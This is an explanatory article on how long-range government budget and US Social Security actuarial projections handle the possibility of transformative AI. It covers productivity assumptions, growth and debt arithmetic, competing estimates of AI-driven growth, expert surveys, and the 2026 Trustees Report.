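# How long-range government fiscal and actuarial projections treat transformative AI

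## What a long-range projection is and what transformative AI would change in it

A long-range fiscal projection shows what a government's debt, or a public pension scheme's finances, would be decades from now if stated laws and economic trends continued. Budget offices, finance ministries and pension actuaries publish them regularly, and most run 30 to 75 years ahead.

Governments project decades ahead because they make promises that last that long. A worker who starts paying into a state pension in 2026, at 22, may still be drawing it in 2096. Whether contributions in the 2090s will cover that pension depends on how many people work then and how much each produces. Health care for an ageing population raises the same problem. Early warning also allows a milder remedy, since a legislature can make a small, gradual rise in the pension age if it announces the change 30 years ahead instead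 of waiting until the money is about to run out.

Every long-range projection needs a figure for the growth of labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Forecasters usually assume a constant rate close to past experience. The trustees of US Social Security, for example, look 75 years ahead and base their rate on historical averages. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would make past averages a poor guide. Economists disagree by a factor of several hundred about the numbers that determine how poor.

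### Projections, sensitivity tests and scenarios

A forecast is what its author expects to happen, whereas a projection is what would happen under given assumptions. For example, if tax and pension law stay as they are and productivity grows at a certain rate, debt will reach a certain level. A projection can rest on assumptions that nobody believes. A budget office may project debt at twice the size of the economy while its staff fully expect the legislature to change the law before then. If the legislature does so and debt never reaches that level, the office has made no error.

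This defence works better for the policy assumptions than for the economic ones. An office that holds tax law fixed avoids guessing about politics, which is reasonable for a neutral body. But it still has to guess about productivity, and it normally picks the rate it thinks most likely. So a long-range projection includes a forecast of technology, even if the office doesn't call it one.

Suppose a country's pension agency assumes that output per hour will rise by 1.5 percent a year. The central projection based on that assumption is called the baseline. The agency then reruns the projection at 1.2 and 1.8 percent, keeping its other assumptions the same. This is called a sensitivity test, and it measures how much the pension balance depends on productivity growth.

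Suppose that AI takes over a large part of office work during the 2030s. Productivity might grow by 5 percent a year, but employment might fall, wages might become a smaller part of national income, and interest rates might rise. Pension contributions, which employers and workers pay out of wages, might lag far behind output. A scenario projects all these changes together. At 1.8 percent, the sensitivity test would normally show the pension fund in better health than in the baseline. The scenario could show it in worse health even though the country would be much richer, and testing a wider range of productivity growth rates would not reveal this.

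### The arithmetic of growth and debt

Economists split the growth of output into its sources with a method called growth accounting:

*output growth = (labour share × growth in hours) + (capital share × growth in capital) + TFP growth*

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States, and the capital share is the rest. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for increases in hours worked and capital, and it includes gains from better technology and organisation. If hours grow by 0.4 percent a year, capital by 2 percent and TFP by 1 percent, output grows by (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 2) + 1, or about 2 percent.

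AI affects more than one part of this sum. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes between AI as an additional form of capital, which lets the economy produce more with existing methods, and AI as a source of TFP, which raises what a given stock of capital and labour can produce. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme case in which US output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In that case, TFP is 13 percent higher and the capital stock is 56 percent higher. An agency that added only the TFP effect to its baseline would miss more than half of the extra output.

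Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 50 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.6 |
| 1.5% | 47 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 35 | 2.7 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 14 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 117 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 500,000 |

An economy that grows 2 percent a year will be 28 percent larger after 50 years than one that grows 1.5 percent a year. Two budget offices can ordinarily disagree by that half point. The differences in the lower rows go beyond ordinary disagreement. To handle them, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest deciding first how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent.

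Growth reaches the public finances through the debt equation:

*next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit*

The debt ratio is government debt divided by GDP. The average interest rate on that debt is r, and the growth rate of GDP is g (both after inflation, or both before it). The primary deficit is spending other than interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. Interest raises the debt and economic growth raises GDP, so the path of the debt ratio depends heavily on the gap between the two rates, r minus g.

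Suppose a government has debt equal to 100 percent of GDP, pays 3 percent interest on it, and borrows only to cover that interest. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, debt rises to about 163 percent of GDP after 50 years. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year, debt falls to about 62 percent. With 4 percent growth, the government could instead run a primary deficit (a deficit before interest payments) of nearly 1 percent of GDP every year and keep its debt at 100 percent of GDP.

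Fast growth from AI would not by itself eliminate public debt, because interest rates tend to rise along with growth. The primary deficit also depends on which incomes grow, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits and many link pensions to earnings.

### From a small gain to explosive growth

A projection needs a numerical definition of "transformative". Growth sustained for years at several times its historical rate would qualify. For a country that usually grows 2 percent a year, that means roughly 6 percent or more. A collapse in labour's share of income would also qualify, even with slower growth. *Explosive* growth is a stricter term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), use it for growth ten times faster than is typical of today's richest economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*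 sets the threshold at 30 percent a year, with the world economy doubling every two to three years.

Korinek and colleagues give the most complete set of inputs that a budget office could use directly in a model. Their figures are for the United States at the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth, % a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
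| Labour share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

They attach no probabilities to these cases and call none of them a prediction. Only the extreme case is transformative by the test above. In that case, total labour income ends up 0.5 percent above its path without AI, while capital income rises by 81 percent.

Most published estimates are near the left of the table. The lowest well-known figure comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks a technology affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of US tasks within a decade and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent on average. Multiplying the two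 gives a rise in TFP of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 of a point a year, which is too small to stand out from a budget office's revisions to its population figures.

The formula's result depends almost entirely on its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of multiplication with 19.9 percent of tasks, a productivity effect of 175 percent extrapolated from experiments with successive language models, and a labour share of costs of 57 percent. It gets a productivity gain of 20 percent over the decade, thirty times Acemoglu's. That extrapolation is bold, but Acemoglu's inputs are also dated. Korinek and colleagues, drawing on field trials and frontier firms, put the gain on an affected task at 35 percent or more, and even their modest case has AI affecting 4 percent of all tasks by 2030.

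Most of the mid-range estimates come from the OECD. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) combines measured gains on individual tasks with data on each industry's exposure to AI and how quickly firms might adopt it, using a model in which industries buy from one another. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, put the labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for highly exposed countries. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reached 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by analogy with earlier technological revolutions.

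All of these are ten-year estimates, and a 50-year projection also needs an assumption about growth after year ten. If AI adds 1.3 points a year to baseline growth of 1.5 percent for a decade, the economy ends up about 14 percent larger than in the baseline and is still 14 percent larger in year 50. If the boost lasts all 50 years, the economy ends up 89 percent larger. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Aghion and Bunel lean towards a temporary boost unless AI also takes over the production of ideas. In one of the few published estimates that extend beyond ten years, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent in 2035 and 3.7 percent in 2075, which also implies that the boost to growth fades.

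The high estimates assume that AI can do workers' jobs. In an ordinary growth model, labour is the one input that nobody can manufacture. Firms can add machines, but each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and yields less than the last, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. AI that replaces the workers would remove this limit, because firms could keep investing output in computers and robots without diminishing returns. Suppose each dollar of such capital yields 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 30 percent of the output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 10 percent a year (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05), even if technology does not improve further. Automated research adds a second feedback loop, in which a larger economy runs more AI researchers, whose discoveries make the capital more productive.

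Tom Davidson made this case at length in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that growth could reach 30 percent a year before the end of the century, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments on both sides and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warned against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 scenarios for a transition to human-level AI also belong to this group. Karger and colleagues summarise a related model of Korinek's in which productivity growth could exceed 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

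*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between the high and low estimates to whether they assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human worker can, including the research that improves AI. The low estimates instead assume incremental gains, held back by slow adoption and by limits to what people want to buy. In growth accounting terms, the low estimates keep labour as a scarce input and make it somewhat more productive, while the high ones turn labour into a kind of capital.

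### The bottleneck objection

A budget office that believes in AGI need not project 30 percent growth. Economists' main objection to such a projection is that output depends on many tasks that complement one another, so the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest. Charles Jones of Stanford calls them weak links. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University made much the same criticism of Davidson's report when he reviewed it for Open Philanthropy.

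The strength of the objection depends on how easily one task can stand in for another. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity of substitution at 0.5, which makes tasks complements. At that value, if some set of tasks became free and unlimited while the amount of all other work stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks. Ten percent of the economy's work done without limit raises output by 11 percent. Half of it doubles output. Even a doubling, spread over 20 years, adds only about 3.5 points a year and then stops. To multiply output by ten, AI would have to take over 90 percent. (Workers who move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones would add something to these figures.)

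Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure this constraint on growth from historical data. In the US industries they studied, capital's productivity on a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore raises output mainly by shifting more tasks from labour to capital, and the gains arrive only as fast as the tasks shift. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

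People who expect faster growth can answer the argument about bottlenecks, but less completely than they sometimes suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complained in 2023 that people who invoked bottlenecks rarely calculated how much acceleration the bottlenecks would still allow. Jones and Tonetti have since made such a calculation. The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE that includes bottlenecks between tasks, and its article *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth above 30 percent once AI performs roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Growth usually still accelerated greatly when the bottlenecks were made much stricter. But the accelerations came within the first five simulated years, which Epoch AI called far too aggressive to be plausible.

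Growth can reach double digits even in a model with bottlenecks. In the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, it reaches 15 percent although tasks are complements and automated research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. (They say this research contribution is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.) Nearly all of the acceleration comes from rapid adoption, with AI performing close to half of today's cognitive work within four years.

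Moll and Imas dispute that speed. They are optimistic about what AI will be able to do and accept that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they argue that such growth would require five conditions to hold together: fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the things AI automates, enough demand and investment to absorb the output, no ruinous cyber incidents, and explosive progress from automated research. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even this sceptical baseline is more than double the growth rate in official projections. They also expressly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, years that a 75-year projection has to cover.

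### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed survey evidence comes from Karger and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. Participants gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

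Overall, the median economist expected GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the team used for comparison were lower for the late 2020s, at 1.9 to 2.1 percent, and the two that extend to the late 2040s have growth of 1.3 and 1.6 percent. If growth were 2.5 percent a year for 50 years, the economy would reach 3.4 times its present size, compared with 2.1 times at 1.5 percent.

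In the rapid case, the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5 percent. Superforecasters said 4 percent and the AI specialists 5.3 percent. The economists cited the decades that electrification, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, as well as ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. They also expected labour force participation to fall from about 62 percent now to 55 percent by 2050, which would matter to a budget office whatever happened to growth.

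Most of the economists forecast growth within historical experience even when asked to suppose something close to AGI, so belief in AGI alone does not explain who is optimistic about growth. The team found that most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would come. The sample is small, and the researchers had approached 4,866 experts to get it, so the exact medians deserve little weight. The spread of opinion is probably more useful. When the team pooled the economists' individual uncertainty, it found a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent by 2050 in the rapid case, which a baseline built on the median leaves out.

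How researchers ask the question also seems to matter. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth to 2030, the median answer was 2.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, its use at work and the time it saves, and fed the median answers into their model. The model projected GDP 8 percent higher by 2030, which is roughly 2 extra points of growth a year. People may be anchoring on familiar growth rates, or the model may overestimate how much AI's abilities raise output, but the two surveys are not enough to tell which.

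Later polls give somewhat higher estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters. In June and July 2026, according to its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. In October, the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists, as reported by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*. Of those economists, 54 percent expected many or nearly all G20 economies to make significant gains from AI within ten years. Because "significant" does not specify a growth rate, this answer is consistent with most of the estimates above.

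The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round from April and May that defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2040 and three quarters by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Both dates fall within a 75-year projection published in 2026, which runs to 2101.

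## US Social Security: a 75-year projection built on past averages

The US government projects the finances of Social Security, its public pension and disability insurance scheme, over 75 years. The 2026 edition runs to 2100. Employees and employers together pay a tax of 12.4 percent on wages up to a yearly cap ($184,500 in 2026). The money goes into two trust funds, one for retirees and survivors and one for disabled workers. About 70 million people draw benefits from them. If a fund uses up its reserves, it can pay out only what it collects.

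### The Trustees and their three sets of assumptions

A Board of Trustees oversees the funds. Four of its six seats belong to the secretaries of the Treasury, Labor, and Health and Human Services and the Commissioner of Social Security. The other two, for representatives of the public, are vacant. The Board has reported to Congress every year since 1941. According to *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), a set of slides by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, the report must cover the funds' operations over the past year and the next five. It must also show whether the funds can pay the benefits that current law promises and, if not, how large a gap Congress would have to close.

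*The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* projects that the combined reserves of Social Security's two trust funds will run out in 2034. Income would then cover 83 percent of promised benefits, falling to 65 percent by 2100. The main summary figure, the actuarial balance, is −4.42 percent. It measures the program's income minus its cost over the 75 years, as a share of the wages it taxes. Congress could therefore close the gap by immediately raising the payroll tax by about 4.4 percentage points.

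These results use the intermediate assumptions, which are the Trustees' best estimates. The low-cost set makes the main assumptions more favorable to the trust funds, and the high-cost set makes them less favorable.

| | High-cost | Intermediate | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, % a year | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.93 |
| Output per hour after 75 years (today = 1) | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Real wage growth from 2035, % a year | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.74 |
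| Unemployment, % | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Labour compensation from 2035, % of GDP | 60.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Children per woman | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| Yearly fall in death rates from 2035, % | 1.24 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Real interest rate, % | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Actuarial balance, % of taxable payroll | −9.42 | −4.42 | −0.64 |
| Combined reserves run out | 2032 | 2034 | 2048 |

If productivity grew by 5 percent a year, output per hour after 75 years would be about 39 times today's level. The official range runs from 2.7 to 4.2 times.

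The low-cost and high-cost sets each change several assumptions together, but the Trustees group the assumptions by their effect on the trust funds, not by whether they would be likely to occur in the same economy. The low-cost set pairs fast productivity growth with low unemployment, a high labour share and slow progress against disease. AI that raised output, displaced workers and improved medicine would combine productivity growth at or well above the low-cost rate with the higher unemployment and lower death rates of the high-cost set, a combination that none of the three sets contains.

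### How the Trustees reach 1.63 percent

The Social Security Administration's actuaries explain the derivation in *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), a memo published in June. They split the economy into sectors and choose a growth rate for output per hour in each.

| Sector | Share of GDP, % | Past growth, 1974–2024, % a year | Assumed growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
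| Nonfarm business | 75 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Farms | 1 | 3.83 | 2.00 |
| Households | 7 | 3.01 | 1.63 |
| Government | 17 (with nonprofits) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Nonprofits | (see above) | 0.29 | 0 |

For nonfarm business, the actuaries start from average productivity growth of 1.88 percent a year over the six complete business cycles between 1969 and 2019. The average for 1959 to 2024 was 2.03 percent, and they assume 2.00 percent for the future. Farm productivity grew much faster as large, capital-intensive farms replaced small ones. The actuaries expect this shift to slow, so they assume 2.00 percent for farms too.

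The zero for government and nonprofits comes from how statisticians measure output. A public school sells nothing at a market price, so the national accounts value its output by what it costs to run, which is mostly staff pay. Within each branch of these sectors, real output from labour equals hours worked multiplied by a fixed rate of pay from a base year, so output per hour cannot change. The small gains in the table came mainly from staff moving between lower-paid and higher-paid branches.

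Household output is almost entirely the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Nobody works any hours to produce it, so the actuaries let it grow at the same rate as the whole economy. That puts the unknown on both sides of the sum:

*total growth = (0.75 + 0.01) × 2.00 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.07 × total growth*

Total growth is therefore 1.52 / 0.93, or 1.63 percent. The low-cost and high-cost rates are 0.30 points above and below it.

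Counting productivity growth outside the business sector as zero would leave out some of the gains from AI. If a tax office used AI to do the same work with half the staff, the national accounts would record about half the output and no rise in productivity. The gain would appear only if the departing staff found productive work elsewhere. With these weights, business productivity would have to grow by about 6.1 percent a year for productivity growth in the whole economy to reach 5 percent.

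The actuaries also hold the weights fixed, with good reason. Some past growth came from workers leaving farms for more productive jobs, which cannot happen again on the same scale because farm work is down to 1.4 percent of all hours. The actuaries expect other shifts between sectors but say their direction is hard to predict. Widespread automation would make fixed weights harder to defend. If AI made business output cheap, people might spend more of their income on schools, care and other services where measured productivity hardly grows, which would lower average productivity growth.

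A single average also hides large swings. Output per hour grew by 2.78 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.48 percent from 1995 to 2005 and 1.36 percent from 2005 to 2024. Three of these four rates lie outside the range of 1.33 to 1.93 percent. The actuaries can defend the narrow range by arguing that fast and slow periods offset each other over 65 years. That defence is fair as long as growth alternates in the same way over the next 75 years, but a lasting change in the trend would invalidate it.

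### AI in the assumptions memo

The chapter on economic assumptions in the online edition of the Social Security Board of Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) does not mention AI. (OASDI is the scheme's formal name, Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance.) The actuaries discuss AI in their memo, as part of a debate over why productivity grew so slowly between 2007 and 2019. On one side, they cite the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that nothing invented since the 1970s compares with electricity or the internal combustion engine, and Dale Jorgenson, who points out that each generation of workers used to be better educated than the last and that this source of growth is running out. On the other side, Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors regard AI as a technology of the same rank as electricity, but expect a delay before it raises productivity because firms must first invest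 and reorganise.

The Social Security Administration's actuaries see an "emerging consensus" that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They quote a 2025 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that AI could raise productivity growth substantially over the coming decade. They find no consensus on how large the effect will be or how long it will last. If AI raises productivity for a time, they write, it will help to lift growth from its slow recent pace to "the higher long-run average growth assumed by the Trustees". The actuaries therefore treat AI as support for the existing 1.63 percent assumption and do not raise that figure to account for AI.

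Two points support this argument. First, suppose that without AI, output per hour would keep growing at 1.36 percent a year, its average since 2005. The Trustees' baseline would then allow for an AI boost of 0.27 percentage points a year for 75 years, which would leave output per hour 22 percent higher in 2100 than it would be without AI. A ten-year boost at the top of the OECD's range would add less. Second, the long-run average already includes the effects of computers and the internet, so another technology with similar effects might only keep growth at that average, especially if gains from education are fading.

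Recent data fit this argument poorly, however. The Social Security Board of Trustees estimates that productivity grew by 1.80 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, faster than the long-run assumption of 1.63 percent. An AI boost from here would therefore push growth further above the assumption rather than up to it. The actuaries are wary of these years because the pandemic distorted them, with productivity jumping in 2020 and falling in 2022. Even so, the projection has growth dropping to an average of 1.61 percent from 2025 to 2031 and staying at 1.63 percent from 2032 onwards, with no period in which AI speeds it up.

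The memo's argument also doesn't account for the size of the uncertainty. A lack of consensus on how much AI will add to growth is a reason to widen the range around the central estimate, but the Trustees kept it at 0.30 percentage points either side, as in 2025. Transformative AI would by definition raise growth far above the average of the past 65 years, so the memo's reasoning applies only to AI that is well short of transformative.

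The Trustees depart from historical averages when they find the evidence convincing. In 2026 they cut the assumed number of children per woman from 1.90 to 1.75, below the historical average, after concluding that birth rates would not return to it. But they based that decision on years of low birth rates, and nobody has comparable data on an economy with advanced AI. If the Trustees waited for such data, they would change their growth assumption only after much of the growth had taken place.

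### From productivity to the trust funds

Productivity affects the trust funds through wages, and the Trustees assume that part of each year's gain does not reach taxable pay. From 2035, they assume that output per hour grows by 1.63 percent a year. The prices workers pay rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces, which subtracts 0.35 percentage points. Health insurance and other fringe benefits take a growing share of compensation, which subtracts 0.09 points, and a slightly shorter working week subtracts another 0.05. Real earnings therefore grow by about 1.15 percent a year.

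Higher wages raise payroll tax revenue immediately and benefits later. When someone retires, the Social Security Administration scales up their earlier earnings in line with national average wages, then averages their 35 highest years. The thresholds in the benefit formula also rise with average wages. So if average real wages grow by 50% between now and 2070, a typical new retiree in 2070 will start with a benefit about 50% larger than today's.

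Once a pension has started, it rises only with consumer prices, so faster real wage growth helps the trust funds. Over 20 years of retirement, a pensioner's benefit keeps the same purchasing power, while the real wages that pay for it grow by 25 percent at the Trustees' intermediate rate and 41 percent at the low-cost rate. If real wages grew by 5 percent a year, they would be about 2.7 times as high after 20 years, and the pension would be far easier to finance. But each new group of retirees starts on a benefit that reflects the higher wages, which offsets part of the gain.

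All of this depends on workers receiving a stable share of what the economy produces. Employees' compensation and the income of the self-employed fell from 61.7 percent of GDP in 2020 to an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025. Under the intermediate assumptions, this share rises to 61.2 percent by 2035 and then stays roughly constant. The actuaries explain that the Trustees believe the shares of labour and capital "tend toward stable proportions in the long run".

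The assumed recovery in labour's share adds about half a percentage point a year to earnings growth over the next ten years, out of a total of 1.72 percent. If the share stayed at 58 percent and GDP were the same, total earnings in 2035 would be about 5 percent lower than projected. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme AI case, labour's share falls steeply rather than recovering.

Past data give some idea of how much a falling labour share could add to Social Security's deficit. Between 1999 and 2024, output per hour grew by 1.66 percent a year, almost exactly the rate the Trustees assume for the future. Real earnings grew by only 0.81 percent a year, and the decline in labour's share reduced earnings growth by 0.34 points a year. If that decline resumed in 2035 and continued to 2100, with productivity growing as in the baseline, labour's share would end near 49 percent of GDP. By the Trustees'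 rule of thumb for slower wage growth, the actuarial deficit would rise from 4.42 to about 5.1 percent of payroll.

A fall in employment could do more damage, because revenue depends on total wages while starting benefits depend on the average wage per worker. If AI displaces a tenth of all workers and the others' wages rise just enough to keep total wages unchanged, payroll tax revenue stays the same but the average wage rises by 11 percent. In time, so do the benefits of new retirees with full careers. People who lose their jobs will eventually draw smaller pensions, but most of that saving comes decades later. The extreme case of Korinek and colleagues is much like this, with total labour income almost unchanged and unemployment near 12 percent. More people might also claim disability benefits; the rate of new awards rose sharply in the 2008 recession.

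The distribution of wages matters too, since earnings above the cap are exempt from the tax. The Trustees assume that about 82.5 percent of covered earnings will fall below the cap. Each percentage-point drop in this share worsens the actuarial balance by about 0.13 percent of payroll. If AI mainly raised the pay of the best-paid workers, GDP and average wages would rise, but the trust funds would receive less revenue than the rise in average wages suggests. The payroll tax also does not apply to income from capital. A 2023 proposal by Representative John Larson would tax investment income above $400,000 at 12.4 percent, which would give the scheme some protection against a falling labour share.

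### What the sensitivity tests and simulations cover

The Social Security Board of Trustees also runs sensitivity tests. The one closest to a productivity test varies real wage growth between the high-cost and low-cost rates.

| Real wage growth from 2035, % a year | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial balance, % of taxable payroll | −5.61 | −4.42 | −3.27 |
| Annual balance in 2100, % of taxable payroll | −8.94 | −6.57 | −4.55 |
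| Combined reserves run out | 2034 | 2034 | 2035 |

Each extra 0.1 percentage points of real wage growth improves the actuarial balance by about 0.19 percent of payroll. The most favourable rate tested removes about a quarter of the deficit and delays the year the reserves run out by one year. If the same rule held far outside the tested range, closing the whole 75-year gap would take real wage growth of about 3.5 percent a year. Productivity growth that fast is plausible only if AI has a large effect, and wages would have to keep up with it, which the labour share models give reason to doubt.

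The Trustees add 5,000 simulations in which birth rates, death rates, immigration, inflation, real wages, unemployment, interest rates and disability rates vary at random. The actuaries fitted the simulations' equations to between 25 and more than 100 years of data, depending on the variable. Without the random variation, each variable would follow its intermediate path. In 95 percent of the runs, the actuarial balance lies between −7.87 and −1.86 percent of payroll, and the reserves run out between 2032 and 2039.

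The simulations can produce decades of unusually fast or slow wage growth, and combinations of favourable and unfavourable outcomes that the three fixed sets of assumptions exclude. Since 2021, they have also allowed the long-run average of each variable to differ from run to run. But the size of the variation is based on the past, so growth at several times its historical rate is practically impossible in the simulations. Labour force participation does not vary at random, and a collapse in labour's share of income could enter only indirectly, as slow wage growth. Interest rates move almost independently of the other variables, so a run with very fast growth would lack the higher interest rates that economists would expect.

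The Trustees warn that, judging by history, there could be "substantial shifts" that the data behind the model do not fully reflect, and that the real uncertainty may be larger than the simulations show. Elsewhere in the report, they write more confidently that costs as a share of payroll are unlikely to fall outside the range between the projections under the low-cost and high-cost assumptions. The warning is the safer guide to AI's possible effects, because that range reflects ordinary variation in the economy and the population.

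### The 2026 revision and its critics

In the 2026 report, the Trustees kept their long-run productivity growth assumption at 1.63 percent, which applies from 2032 onwards, but raised the growth rates for the years before 2032. Accounts of the report can therefore seem to contradict one another. The actuaries' memo states that the long-run assumption has not changed since 2025, while *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report*, by the budget watchdog Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, states that the Trustees now expect stronger productivity growth over the next decade.

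The Social Security Board of Trustees now projects that productivity will grow by an average of 1.62 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, up by 0.05 points from the previous report. It projects that real earnings will grow by 1.72 percent a year, up from 1.44. After ten years, the faster growth leaves output per hour about 0.5 percent higher and real earnings nearly 3 percent higher, and earnings then stay on the higher path. The changes improve the actuarial balance by 0.10 percent of payroll. The productivity revision directly accounts for less than a fifth of the faster earnings growth, so attributing the whole improvement to productivity is a little misleading. The Trustees also expect fewer workers, so projected GDP in 2035 is 1.5 percent lower than in the 2025 report.

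The revision shows that a temporary change in growth can have a permanent effect in the Trustees' framework. The Trustees could represent a ten-year AI boost the same way, by raising the growth rates for the first decade and keeping 1.63 percent afterward.

Munnell (2026), in *Social Security’s Financial Outlook*, an issue brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, called the productivity revision unpersuasive. She welcomed the lower birth rate and immigration assumptions as more realistic, but argued that the Trustees partly masked the damage from them with optimistic changes to productivity and death rates. She noted that the Trustees raised their near-term productivity figure even though the actuaries' memo takes no position on whether productivity growth will pick up and leaves the effect of AI open, and that the Congressional Budget Office projects productivity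 growth of only 1.3 percent a year for roughly the same decade.

Munnell has a point about the explanation, since the memo devotes far more space to the unchanged long-run rate than to the near-term rate that was revised. Her objection to the number itself is weaker, because growth of 1.62 percent would still be slower than the 1.80 percent of 2019 to 2025, and the Trustees attribute the revision to recent data and a better near-term outlook, not to AI. Undoing the revision would raise the actuarial deficit from 4.42 to 4.52 percent of payroll. Her criticism does show that the Trustees usually face pressure to assume slower growth, because pension analysts worry that optimistic assumptions will hide a shortfall. There is some historical basis for that worry. Munnell lists worse economic assumptions, mainly lower productivity growth and the effects of the Great Recession, as the second-largest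 reason the deficit has grown since 1983.

Outside experts have also advised the Trustees to be cautious. The independent Social Security Advisory Board periodically appoints a technical panel to review the assumptions. The 2015 panel recommended keeping the long-run rate at 1.68 percent. By 2019 the Trustees had lowered it to 1.63 percent, and that year's panel recommended lowering it further, to 1.55 percent. The Trustees did not, and the 2026 report also uses 1.63 percent. Both panels met before the release of ChatGPT, so their advice is poor evidence of what AI will do.

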